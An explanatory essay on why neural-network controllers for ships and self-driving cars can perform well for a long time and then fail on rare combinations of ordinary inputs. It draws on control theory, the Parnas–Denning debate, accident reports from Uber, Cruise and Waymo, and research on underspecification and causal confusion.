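# Why learned controllers for vehicles and ships can work well for a long time and then fail on a rare combination of inputs

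## What is a learned controller, and what is a rare-input failure?

A controller is the part of a machine that continually sets its steering, throttle or brakes, using measurements of what the machine is doing. Engineers traditionally wrote controllers as formulas. A learned controller is a program, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data or simulated trials. A neural network is a very long formula containing numbers, called weights, that an automatic procedure adjusts until the outputs are right. Researchers have trained such programs to hold a ship's heading, dock a vessel and steer small unmanned boats, and several car companies now build their driving software largely this way.

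A learned controller can perform well for months and then act erratically when several familiar conditions occur together for the first time. By then, people have usually come to rely on the machine.

### The closed loop

A ship's autopilot is a simple example of a controller. According to BSI's *Ships and marine technology heading control systems*, its job is to keep a preset heading "with minimum operation of the ship's steering gear". A gyrocompass measures the heading, and the autopilot subtracts it from the heading the crew asked for to get the heading error. It uses this error and the rate of turn to calculate a rudder angle. The rudder then turns the ship, which changes the measurements on which the next rudder order depends, so the controller and ship form a closed loop. Engineers call the ship's side of the loop the plant.

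*PID Control*, a course chapter on ship autopilots, describes the plant with one equation:

T × (change in turn rate per second) + turn rate = K × rudder angle + disturbance

K sets the ship's final turn rate for a given rudder angle, and T, the time constant, sets how quickly the ship approaches that rate. The chapter's example ship has a T of 10 seconds. With the rudder held over, it reaches about a tenth of its final turn rate after one second and 95% after thirty seconds. Learned ship controllers have to cope with the same lag. *JaxNaviSim* (2026), a simulator for maritime navigation, includes this lag, and *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* (2022) mentions delays of several time steps between reversing the rudder and reversing the turn.

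The conventional autopilot for this ship multiplies the heading error by one fixed number and the turn rate by another, then combines the results into a rudder angle. Its designer can work out its behavior on paper, including its faults, before the ship sails. With the heading-error term alone, the example ship settles smoothly if the first number has a magnitude of 0.025 or less, and swings about its course if the magnitude is larger. At 0.025, a steady outside disturbance of 0.005 radians per second leaves the ship permanently about eleven degrees off its heading, which is terrible performance for an autopilot.

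A learned controller occupies the same place in the loop. In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) define a controller as a function from a target and the current state (the quantities that describe the plant at one moment) to a control input. This definition covers both a one-line formula and a neural network. The network in *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surface Vehicle Control* (2025) steers a small unmanned vessel. It takes six inputs: forward speed, sideways speed, turn rate, distance to the goal, and the sine and cosine of the goal's bearing. It has two layers of 128 units and outputs one command for each of the two thrusters. If the layers are fully connected, the network has about 17,700 weights, compared with two numbers in the textbook autopilot. Nobody sets that many weights by hand or can tell from them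 how far the boat will drift in a crosswind.

### Two ways to train one

One way to train a controller is to have it copy someone who can already do the job. *Machine Learning for Naval Architecture, Ocean and Marine Engineering* (2021) describes a docking system that Shuai and colleagues built in 2019. A skilled captain docked the ship with a joystick while a computer recorded the ship's situation and the captain's commands. A training program then adjusted a network until its rudder and propeller commands matched the captain's as closely as possible. A network can also copy a conventional controller. *A neural network based heading and position control system of a ship* (2022) used a well-tuned one to generate training data for a network with only ten neurons in its hidden layer. In a 20° turn, the network's heading error stayed within about 0.4°, against an allowed 1°.

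The other way is trial and error against a score, called reinforcement learning. The program tries rudder angles, normally in simulation, and receives a number, the reward, after each one. Training adjusts the weights to favour actions that earn more reward. In *Comparison of path following in ships using modern and traditional controllers* (2023), the reward combines the distance from the intended track, the error in course and the distance still to go, with a bonus of 100 for arriving. *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* uses a reward with five parts: heading, distance, a collision penalty, traffic rules, and a "comfort" term that discourages steering when there is little risk of collision. Training improves only what the reward measures, so without the comfort term a trained ship might alter course far more often than any human helmsman would. *Control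 of Marine Robots in the Era of Data-Driven Intelligence* (2025), a survey of the field, describes some marine controllers that mix the two methods.

Both methods optimise an average. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) defines copying as minimising the mismatch with the expert "on average, over the expert demonstrations", and a reinforcement learner likewise improves its expected score over its trials. How much a situation affects what the controller learns therefore depends on the training distribution, meaning the range of situations in training and how often each occurs. A situation that fills one millionth of the demonstrations contributes about one millionth of the sum, so the network can get it badly wrong with almost no effect on the average. A heavy penalty for collisions helps only if the dangerous situation turns up in the trials. Schoellig and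 colleagues list the safety and stability guarantees of trial-and-error learning without a model of the plant as "none intrinsic".

### Learning the whole task, or part of it

The unmanned boat's controller learns the whole task of turning measurements into thruster commands. Many larger systems use learning only for some stages, such as recognising objects in camera images (perception) or choosing a path (planning), and use ordinary code for the rest. This affects where a failure can start. If only perception is learned, the hand-written code may respond correctly to a wrong description of the road, and an investigator can find that description in the log. A single network that turns sensor data directly into steering commands may leave no such record.

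Robotaxis used to be the obvious example of partly learned controllers, but they no longer fit that category neatly. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Tesla, Wayve and Waabi now develop networks that take in raw sensor data and directly output steering commands. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, keeps separate components but uses learned ones at nearly every stage. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data, another that interprets unusual scenes, and a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and proposes paths for the car. Engineers train them jointly, passing error signals back through the whole chain. A Waymo researcher quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* says that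 "end-to-end" describes a training method, and that a system trained this way can still have modules.

Waymo's design keeps intermediate outputs that engineers can read, such as objects and road layout, and a separate validation layer checks every proposed path before the car follows it. Waymo calls this layer non-negotiable in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), but also describes it as "AI-based", so an unfamiliar combination of inputs could in principle mislead both the driving system and the validation layer. Waymo's vice president of onboard software told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar, but gave no figures. Axios noted that the standards Waymo recommends would favour Waymo.

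### What makes a combination rare

A rare combination is a set of input values that are each common alone but seldom or never occur together. For example, a coastal freighter's training voyages might include many hours without cargo, many hours at slow speed and many hours with a strong wind from behind, but no hour with all three at once. If the ship later came into port empty and slow with a strong wind from behind, an alarm that checked each input separately would not go off, because every reading would be within its usual range. The network would still have to produce a rudder angle for a combination that was not in its training data.

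This kind of failure differs from one caused by a worn part. A sticking rudder valve makes the ship respond differently to the same order, and a new valve fixes the problem. The network's weights don't wear. Unless someone retrains it or it keeps learning in service, the network computes the same function on its five-hundredth day as on its first, so the flaw was already there at delivery.

An ordinary coding error is also there at delivery, but the programmer didn't intend it, and somebody can usually find the faulty line and correct it. The failing network has no faulty line to find, because the training procedure ran as intended and produced weights that fit the data well.

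A rare-input failure also differs from a deliberate attack. An attacker searches for a bad input and supplies it, so it hardly matters how rarely that input would arise by itself. In a rare-input failure, weather, traffic and loading produce the combination by chance, and the first question is how often that happens.

### The arithmetic of coincidence

If several independent conditions each hold 1% of the time, and the controller takes one reading a second, two of them will coincide about every three hours (0.01 × 0.01, or one reading in 10,000). Three will coincide about every 12 days (one reading in a million), and four about every three years (one in 100 million).

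Those are averages, so a ship that sails nonstop for a year has a 73% chance of not encountering the four-way coincidence. In a fleet of a hundred such ships, one would encounter it about every 12 days. Waymo says its cars handle "one in a million events" every week.

The figures also apply to only one particular set of conditions. With twenty such conditions, three or more will hold at once about every 17 minutes. Most of these coincidences must be harmless, because otherwise learned controllers would fail within hours. Only a few of the many possible combinations cause failures, and nobody knows exactly which ones.

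Real conditions are not independent, though. Suppose steep waves, spray on the sensors and large rudder angles are each present 1% of the time overall. Suppose also that a gale blows 1% of the time, and that during a gale each of the three is present half the time, independently of the others. All three then coincide in one second out of 800, more than a thousand times as often as you would get by multiplying their overall shares. Other conditions, such as dense fog and a gale, seldom occur together, and multiplication overstates how often they do.

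The training data contains many examples of conditions that often occur together, but few or none of conditions that rarely do, even when each is common on its own. Which conditions occur together depends on the route and the season, so a ship that moves to a new route can encounter in its first week a combination that almost never occurred on its old one.

Nor are real conditions momentary. Fog lasts for hours. If each condition comes in spells of a given length, an overlap of three independent ones lasts on average a third of that length. The overlaps still fill one millionth of the total time, so longer ones must come less often:

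| Each condition lasts | A three-way overlap lasts about | Average time between overlaps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second, drawn afresh each second | 1 second | 12 days |
| 1 minute | 20 seconds | 230 days |
| 10 hours | 3 hours 20 minutes | 380 years |

With ten-hour spells, most ships would be scrapped without meeting the combination. A ship that did meet it would get about 12,000 unfamiliar readings in a row, over roughly three hours. One bad rudder order barely moves a ship with a ten-second time constant, so a one-second coincidence would probably pass unnoticed, but three hours of bad orders would be much more serious.

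### The exchange in *Communications of the ACM*

In *Learning Machine Learning*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, Lewis and Denning (2018) discussed whether neural networks could be trusted in critical uses such as medical diagnosis and fire control. They wrote that a network is quite reliable on inputs from its training set, but that critical systems will receive new and often unanticipated inputs, and there are numerous examples of networks responding poorly to inputs they were not trained on. They called this the "fragility" problem. They concluded that no one could know that the response to a new input would not cause a disaster, and that people could only experiment with inputs the network had not been trained on and build up trust slowly.

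David Parnas, a software engineer with long experience of American defence projects, replied to Lewis and Denning in a letter in February 2019. He argued that machine learning is not generally the way to the most reliable solution, and that a trained network may fail unexpectedly on data radically different from its training set. Lewis and Denning answered that they would have said much the same, but added that getting a solution quickly is a powerful motive even when nobody understands the solution. Two other readers, Zhou and Sun, soon objected that networks also fail on data very close to the training set. Lewis and Denning's term "untrained inputs" fits the freighter with a gale astern better than Parnas's "radically different", which is too narrow because each reading is ordinary and only the combination is new.

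Both sides of the exchange gave opinions, and neither measured how often such failures happen. Parnas is more useful on why their rarity matters. In *My Concerns About Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides, Parnas (2018) wrote, "Programs that almost always work can be the most dangerous." In *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Parnas (2017) explained that people learn to depend on such programs, that a failure may go undetected, and that even users who notice it may not be ready to carry on without the device. People would soon stop trusting a program that failed every day, so they would not come to depend on it.

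Large conventional programs also have more combinations of inputs than anyone can test, and they too can run for years before an unusual coincidence makes them fail. Parnas partly agrees that the problem extends beyond learned controllers. In 1985 he resigned from an advisory panel on the American missile-defence programme, and he explained in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* why the programme's software would not be trustworthy. In his answer to Zhou and Sun, he wrote that the danger exists whenever developers do not know precisely what their program will do, and that people build systems so complex and badly structured that developers rarely know.

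Parnas does not concede, however, that the two cases are equal. He wants physics and mathematics to guarantee correctness, with collected data used only to improve performance. He is plainly right about the one-line autopilot, since a few lines of algebra show how the modelled ship will respond to any heading error. But size probably matters as much to this argument as training does. Hand-written code has a much smaller advantage when a driving program is enormously long and written by hundreds of people. The ship controller, with ten hidden neurons, is also far easier to analyse than the networks with millions of neurons that Lewis and Denning despaired of reading.

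## Which failures of this kind are on record at sea and on the road?

There is no well-attested public record of a ship whose neural steering worked well for a long time and then failed on an unusual combination of conditions. Several road accidents and recalls look like this kind of failure, but the official documents describe what the car did in much more detail than which part of the software failed, and a learned component is usually only the likely cause.

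### The neural autopilots of the 1990s

The engineers who first tried neural networks in ship autopilots worried about changing conditions. A ship handles differently when it slows down, takes on cargo or enters shallow water, so steering settings that suit one voyage may not suit the next. *A Self-Organising Fuzzy Logic Autopilot for Small Vessels* (Polkinghorne, 1994) gives the example of a fishing boat taking its catch on board. Existing autopilots were not hard to improve on, because manufacturers seldom tuned them to a particular boat. They used preset numbers for a broad class of vessel and added a few adjustments that Polkinghorne thought most users were unlikely to understand.

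Several early groups, including Richter and Burns, and Simensen and Murray-Smith, trained networks to imitate a PID controller. A PID controller is the textbook autopilot plus a third term, which builds up while a heading error persists and so removes the permanent offset a steady wind would otherwise cause. *Artificial Intelligence Techniques Applied to Automatic Ship Guidance* is a thesis on whether a network could instead learn course-keeping and track-keeping from the person steering a specific vessel.

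Unar's *Ship steering control using feedforward neural networks* (1999) is probably the most systematic of these early projects. Unar took a series of conventional controllers, each designed for a different operating condition, and trained a single network to reproduce all of them. The network's weights stayed fixed after training, which Unar considered an advantage over autopilots that keep adjusting themselves, because an engineer can investigate the limits of a fixed controller in simulation.

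Most of the training data came from simulation too. Unar used mathematical models of three different ships: the Zeefakkel, a Mariner-class merchant ship and a 210,000-tonne tanker. The Zeefakkel network had to change course at speeds from 3 to 15 metres per second. For another network, Unar used measurements from a physical scale model of a supply ship, CyberShip I, which a colleague had recorded in a Norwegian laboratory while testing a conventional controller. The manoeuvres for that network were pairs of turns, such as 20° one way and then 20° the other. One pair was larger, at 40°, and another was uneven, at 5° and 15°.

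Unar's work covers only course changes and leaves autopilots that cope with outside disturbances, such as wind and waves, to further research. Unar tested four loadings on the tanker and four water depths on the merchant ship. If the same ship had gone through both series, varying one condition at a time would have covered seven of the sixteen combinations of loading and depth. Such a programme of tests leaves out ordinary cases like a heavily laden ship in shallow water.

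Polkinghorne tested a different kind of controller at sea. After reviewing neural networks, Polkinghorne chose instead to use fuzzy logic, a method that blends hand-written rules such as "if the error is large, use a lot of rudder". The finished autopilot adjusted the strength of its own rules during use, so it was a learned controller. In full-scale trials on a Tarquin 41, a small vessel, an earlier version with fixed rules made a 90° turn and then a 30° turn 140 seconds later, and the self-adjusting version held a heading of 260°. Polkinghorne also simulated boats between 7.5 and 15 metres long, and reported that both versions steered significantly better than a PID autopilot.

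None of these projects tested a controller in anything like long service. A trial of a few minutes can show that a controller turns a boat neatly, but it will almost never reveal a failure that requires three unrelated conditions to coincide. The projects therefore show that learned ship controllers can work, but provide almost no information about how often they fail.

### Trial-and-error autopilots and drone boats

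Since 2020, researchers have mostly switched from copying to reinforcement learning, and most of the resulting ship controllers have steered only simulated ships. The small unmanned vessel with two thrusters described earlier is an exception. Its developers tested it on the water with added drag on one side and an off-centre payload, and reported that it coped reliably. But the tests were short and covered only disturbances the developers had thought of.

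The best-known recent accidents with uncrewed vessels involved the US Navy. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a drone boat had stalled during a test off California the month before. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second drone boat ran into its side, went over its deck and landed back in the water. The companies Saronic and BlackSea built the two boats. A few weeks earlier, another BlackSea vessel suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and its captain went into the water.

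According to Reuters's sources, software failures and human error caused both accidents, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. That sounds more like a messaging fault between two programs than a neural network failing on an unfamiliar input. The Navy has not published a technical cause, so the role of any learned component is unknown. The boats were also still being tested and had no long record of working well.

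### The missing ship

Parnas's warnings about programs that almost always work are relevant to ships, but his February 2019 letter in *Communications of the ACM* doesn't describe a ship failure. Its one worked example is a search program that moves the most requested items to the top of its list. The program gets faster until people start asking for different things, then slows down until it has adapted. The cases in *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence* come from the early decades of AI research. One concerns a 1967 thesis about a program that answered questions about drawings. The program worked in the student's demonstration but failed repeatedly when Parnas, who was on the examining committee, typed his own inputs. The case illustrates the limits of demonstrations, but it doesn't involve a vehicle or ship.

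The lack of a recorded failure on a ship is weak evidence that neural steering is safe at sea, because very few ships seem to have used it long enough for a rare failure to appear. Polkinghorne described the PID autopilot as widespread across the globe in 1994, and the learned replacements since then have mostly stayed in laboratories and short trials. The nearest historical parallel is the X-15 rocket plane, whose self-adjusting control system contributed to a fatal accident in 1967.

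### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car running Uber's driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents, is the most informative document on a failure of this kind. Uber gave the investigators a playback of what the sensors and software had recorded, so they could reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in detail.

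The software's earlier record was decent but imperfect. The NTSB counted 37 crashes involving Uber test cars in self-driving mode during the previous eighteen months, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit Uber's. On the night of the crash, the car was on its second lap of a mapped 11.2-mile loop and had driven itself for about 19 minutes. It reported no sensor or system failures.

Several conditions then coincided. It was dark, though the street lights were on. Herzberg was crossing away from any crosswalk. She was on foot but had a bicycle beside her, and the bicycle's reflectors faced forwards and backwards, not towards the car. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out what the software made of her:

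| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Along the next lane and nowhere, alternately |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
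| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Herzberg was walking steadily across the road the whole time. The car had recorded many of her positions, and two successive ones would have been enough to calculate her sideways speed. But whenever the software changed an object's classification, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it fell back on the typical movement of the new class. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary.

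Even if the software had correctly classified her as a pedestrian, it would not have assumed a destination for her, because she was away from a crosswalk. It might still have predicted that she would cross, but only from her measured movement and only while it kept classifying her as a pedestrian. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical annex to the investigation, states that the design had not considered jaywalkers.

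The car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour when it first detected her, roughly 110 metres away. Uber's software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, and could increase its braking by up to 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits the car needed about 41 metres to stop, so it had to start braking about two seconds before impact to avoid hitting her. The software identified the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to stop in time.

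The car then did nothing for one second, because Uber had programmed a pause before any emergency braking. Uber feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The pause was meant to give the software time to check the hazard or the human operator time to take over, but the car did not warn the operator when the pause began. If the car could still avoid a crash after the pause, it would brake as hard as its limits allowed. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gently, without braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

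The operator was supposed to intervene when the software failed. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), she was watching a video on a mobile device, and Uber had cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one less than five months earlier. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing one. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's collision warning and automatic brakes while its software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the accident with those systems working, and the car avoided the collision in 17 and hit the pedestrian at under 10 miles an hour in the other three.

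A learned component was probably partly at fault. Companies building such cars in 2018 normally used trained networks to classify objects, and one would expect such a network to switch between "vehicle" and "bicycle" when given a person with a bicycle in the dark. However, the NTSB did not examine the classifier's training. The switching would also have done much less harm if the rest of the program had kept the pedestrian's earlier positions. Engineers chose both the rule that discarded those positions and the one-second pause. After the crash, Uber changed both the handling of past positions and the emergency braking.

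It is also debatable whether this combination was rare. People walk bicycles across roads at night, and a program that could not handle them was unfinished. The Tempe crash is the best evidence available of how a recognition error becomes a collision, but it is a rather poor example of a mature system failing on a rare combination of inputs.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

Cruise, then owned by General Motors, had a much longer record, and claimed more than five million driverless miles by the autumn of 2023. On the night of 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour.

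Cruise had designed the car to move out of traffic after a minor collision. This is usually the right response to a side impact, but a car must not move when someone is under it. Exponent, the engineering firm that Cruise's lawyers hired to investigate, found that the software had wrongly identified the collision as a side impact and had lost track of where the pedestrian was.

Cruise recalled 950 cars that November to replace their software. It said in its filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, that the fault could occur after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. Cruise estimated that, without the new software, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, it would have expected between 0.05 and 0.5 such collisions in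 its first five million miles, so even a careful reading of its driving record would probably have shown nothing wrong.

This crash is a much better example than Tempe of a system that works well until a rare coincidence. Two collisions had to happen within moments of each other, and the second had to leave the victim where the software would lose track of her. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the part that misclassified the impact was a trained network or ordinary code with thresholds. Pulling over after a side impact looks like a hand-written rule, which someone could have read and questioned beforehand.

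### Two Waymo cars and one pickup

The clearest road case of an unfamiliar combination of inputs is probably Waymo's accident in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. A tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards, and the pickup was hitched so badly that it sat at an angle across a turning lane and a traffic lane. A Waymo car drove into it. The tow truck didn't stop, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither car had passengers, and the damage was minor.

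Waymo's cars had by then driven more than seven million miles with nobody at the wheel, and had surely encountered many pickups, tow trucks and vehicles standing at odd angles. But this towed pickup pointed one way while moving another. Waymo said its software mispredicted the pickup's motion because of the persistent mismatch between its orientation and the tow truck's. The company began installing a fix on 20 December, finished by 12 January, and filed a recall of 444 vehicles in February 2024.

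The second collision is more instructive because cars with the same software have the same weights, so they tend to make the same mistake when they see the same thing. If one human driver misjudges a strange load, the next may well get it right, since people differ in experience and attention. Putting more cars with the same software on the road may create more chances to meet the rare case without adding independent judgements about how to handle it.

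Waymo traced the error to its prediction of another vehicle's movement. Its current system uses a trained network for that task, so a learned component was probably involved. Outsiders cannot check this because Waymo did not publish the network's outputs or say how many similar examples were in its training data.

### Water and smoke

In May 2026 Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they slowed down for flooded roads but still drove into the water. Waymo's fleet was by then the most experienced in the industry, with more than 200 million miles driven, although the company had also recalled software over how it handled stopped school buses and closed freeways.

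Something in the system must have detected a reason to slow down, so it probably did not miss the water entirely. There are at least two other possible explanations. The perception software may have recognised standing water but badly underestimated its depth, which is hard to judge from the surface. Or it may have assessed the water well enough, and the planning software may have treated slowing down as sufficient, as it would be for a puddle. A recognition failure and a bad decision call for different repairs, and the car's behaviour alone does not show which occurred. Waymo uses learned components at nearly every stage, so one was almost certainly involved, but how much it contributed to the failure is unknown.

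In July 2026, Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, issued a recall concerning smoke. Smoke poses a similar problem to water, because a car can reasonably drive through a thin haze but should not enter a thick cloud beside a fire, and there is no sharp line between the two. Here too, it is unknown whether a learned component caused the problem.

### A failure traced to the network

The strongest evidence linking a trained network to a dangerous error comes from a test rather than an accident. Zhou and Sun tested the part of Baidu's Apollo driving software that finds obstacles with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light and records them as a cloud of points. They took recorded scenes and added ten random points outside the area where the car would drive, which should not have affected the detection of obstacles on the road. In 27 of 1,000 tests, the software failed to detect an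 obstacle after the points were added.

They then removed as many of the added points as they could. They reported in Communications of the ACM in August 2019 that one point was enough to cause the failure in 24 of the 27 cases, and two were enough in the other three. A typical scene had more than 100,000 points, so the change was about the size of a speck of dust in the air. The original scenes came from Apollo's own training data. Baidu's team confirmed that this might happen and attributed it to the system being "deep learning trained".

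Zhou and Sun's tests show that the learned component itself was at fault, which none of the accident reports does, but they don't show that a car would have crashed. They tested single snapshots, and a moving car takes many in a second, so an obstacle that disappears from one will often be back in the next. Ordinary code can compensate for the missing snapshot by storing where the object was. Uber's software in Tempe is an example of what can happen when the code discards that information instead.

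### What the cases share, and which cases go unrecorded

In the accidents where the cause is known in any detail, the car's software detected something but misidentified it or wrongly predicted what it would do next. Uber's software detected Herzberg more than five seconds before impact, and Cruise's registered a collision. The car then did what would have been reasonable if the software's description had been right, such as continuing past a stationary object or clearing the lane after a side impact. These failures are hard to spot from inside the system because each later stage works normally on a wrong description.

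Hand-written rules also caused much of the harm, at least in Uber's case and probably in Cruise's. The networks may still have been at fault, but the public record doesn't support blaming these failures on one unreliable learned part in an otherwise sound system.

The record is also a very skewed sample of failures. A failure usually becomes public only when a car hits something on a public road or a company decides that a fault is serious enough for a recall. If a network produces an absurd output for half a second on an empty street, only the company's logs record it. Failures in simulation and most failures at sea also stay private, and the public knows about the Navy's collisions because people talked to Reuters.

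Companies have reasons to say little even when the law requires a report. Since 2021 NHTSA has ordered them to report crashes involving automated cars, but they can claim that their description of the crash is confidential business information. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian, and the company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. Recall filings describe the circumstances of a fault and its remedy, but rarely what the training data contained. Without that information, nobody outside the company can tell whether a combination of inputs was new to the network.

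A system's design also affects what it records. The NTSB could explain the Tempe crash because Uber's software logged a label and a predicted path for each object at each moment. A single network running from sensors to steering might not have logged these. The best-explained failures will therefore tend to come from partly hand-written systems, which may make hand-written rules seem more to blame for failures than they are.

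In the post *AI and safety*, a contributor to a system-safety mailing list proposed a database of incidents in which AI systems had behaved in totally unexpected ways, whether or not any danger resulted. The contributor reasoned that safety engineers can guard only against failures they have thought of, and a learned system may fail in ways nobody has thought of. Such a database would include a half-second error on an empty street as well as a fatal crash. Existing public records list mainly crashes, so dividing the failures in them by the miles driven would underestimate how often these systems make errors.

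## Why does a network go wrong on a combination whose parts are all familiar?

Training adjusts a network's weights to make its error small on the examples in the data, but it does not directly limit the network's output on other inputs. That output comes from the same weights, which were chosen only to fit the examples. Real inputs almost never match a training example exactly, so networks are useful only because their output on new inputs is often good, though training does not guarantee that it will be.

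### An autopilot with one bad corner

Suppose an autopilot has two inputs, heading error e and turn rate r, each scaled between -1 and 1. A positive e means the ship points to one side of its course, and a positive r means it is swinging further to that side. The correct rudder command is e + r. The training data cover the full range of each input but contain no case where e + r is above 1.5. This gap could easily arise if the data came from a good helmsman, who would seldom let a ship point far off course while it was still swinging away fast.

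Now take a network that computes this formula:

rudder = e + r - 8 × max(0, e + r - 1.5)

The last term is a very common building block of modern networks, a unit that outputs zero until its input passes a threshold and then rises in a straight line. The sum e + r never passes 1.5 in the data, so the unit outputs zero on every example and the network is exactly right on all of them. Beyond the data it goes badly wrong:

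| e | r | Right command | Network's command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.9 | -1.3 |

In the last row, the network turns the rudder the wrong way when the ship most needs to come back. The missing cases fill only about 3% of the square of possible inputs, and the command has the wrong sign in about 1% of the square.

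Training that only reduces the error on the data can't repair the faulty unit. It adjusts each weight according to how much a small change in that weight would alter the error. Changing the 8 to 7, or even to 800, has no effect because the network multiplies it by zero on every example. Holding back some of the data as a test doesn't reveal the fault, since the held-back data also lacks the combination. Some training procedures also shrink every weight slightly at each step, which would eventually remove the effect of an idle unit. In a real network, however, a unit that causes errors in one region often reduces them in another, so shrinking its weights would make the network worse on the data.

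A bench test that raises one input at a time would also miss the fault. If a tester raises either e or r to its limit while the other stays near zero, the sum only reaches about 1. With e at its limit, the tester would have to raise r above 0.5 to see the fault. Testing all four corners of the square would expose it, but the number of corners doubles with every added input.

The example is contrived, since adding two numbers doesn't require a network and training would be unlikely to arrive at exactly this formula. It proves that a network can get perfect results on the data and still have a dangerous fault, but not that training often produces one.

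### Equally good networks that disagree

Researchers can test how fully real training data determines a network's behaviour by training the same network several times, each time starting from different random weights and presenting the examples in a different order. If the data fully determined the behaviour, the trained networks would agree on every input.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different networks that do equally well on ordinary test data. Its simplest example is a model of an epidemic with two unknown numbers, the rate of transmission and the length of the illness. Early case counts show only how fast infections are growing, and many pairs of values give the same growth. Two versions of the model can therefore fit the early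 weeks identically but predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image-recognition networks that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. On ordinary test photographs, the networks averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of only about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's score on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its score on the pixelated ones. All 50 networks did badly on the pixelated photographs, so pixelation affected accuracy far more than the seed did.

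Differences between seeds can be much larger in driving. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained networks to copy an expert program in a driving simulator. They compared two networks that differed only in their seeds, in heavy traffic in an unfamiliar town and weather. One ran into other vehicles more often, while the other tended to stop when nothing threatened it and ran out of time. They reported that the success rate in dense traffic could change by up to 42% across twelve training runs. Starting from weights already trained on photographs reduced this figure only to 38%, although it helped a lot on empty streets.

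A developer who retrains a controller on the same data may therefore get one with different faults but the same test score. In principle, some network with that score may not have the fault, but the developer can't identify it with the ordinary test.

### Cues that only accompany the right action

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where the data favour a wrong rule, so that every network trained on them tends to develop the same fault. Networks trained to copy an expert are particularly prone to this problem.

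de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate it with a network that learns to drive from pictures of the road and the dashboard. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings the light is an excellent guide to whether the driver is braking, so the network may learn to brake when the light is on. But once the network is driving, the light comes on only if the network has already braked. A pedestrian close ahead and an unlit brake light are both ordinary inputs, but they rarely stay together in the recordings for long, because the human driver brakes. With the network driving, they can stay together until the car hits the pedestrian.

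The brake light is a thought experiment, but de Haan and colleagues also tested the effect. They trained networks to copy experts at several simple control tasks and video games, and gave some of the networks the expert's previous action as an extra input. In Pong, a small symbol in a corner of the screen showed the previous move. Networks with the symbol predicted the expert's moves in unseen recordings more accurately than networks without it, but scored lower when they played the game. In some tasks, networks with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, and in others they never caught up.

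Earlier simulated driving experiments by Wang and colleagues show the same pattern. A network that received the car's recent path had a lower prediction error than one that didn't (0.83 against 0.99), but it needed more interventions (2.9 against 1.3) and had more collisions (6.5 against 3.4). The collision counts varied widely, so the doubling is only a rough figure. The usual test on held-back recordings favoured the network that drove worse because the expert was still driving in those recordings, and the car's recent path, though a misleading cue, still predicted the expert's actions.

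*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) treats repeating the previous action as a widespread form of the problem. A ship controller could learn the same shortcut. A helmsman often holds one rudder angle for many seconds, so a network that received the last order and repeated it would be right on most readings but wrong whenever the order had to change.

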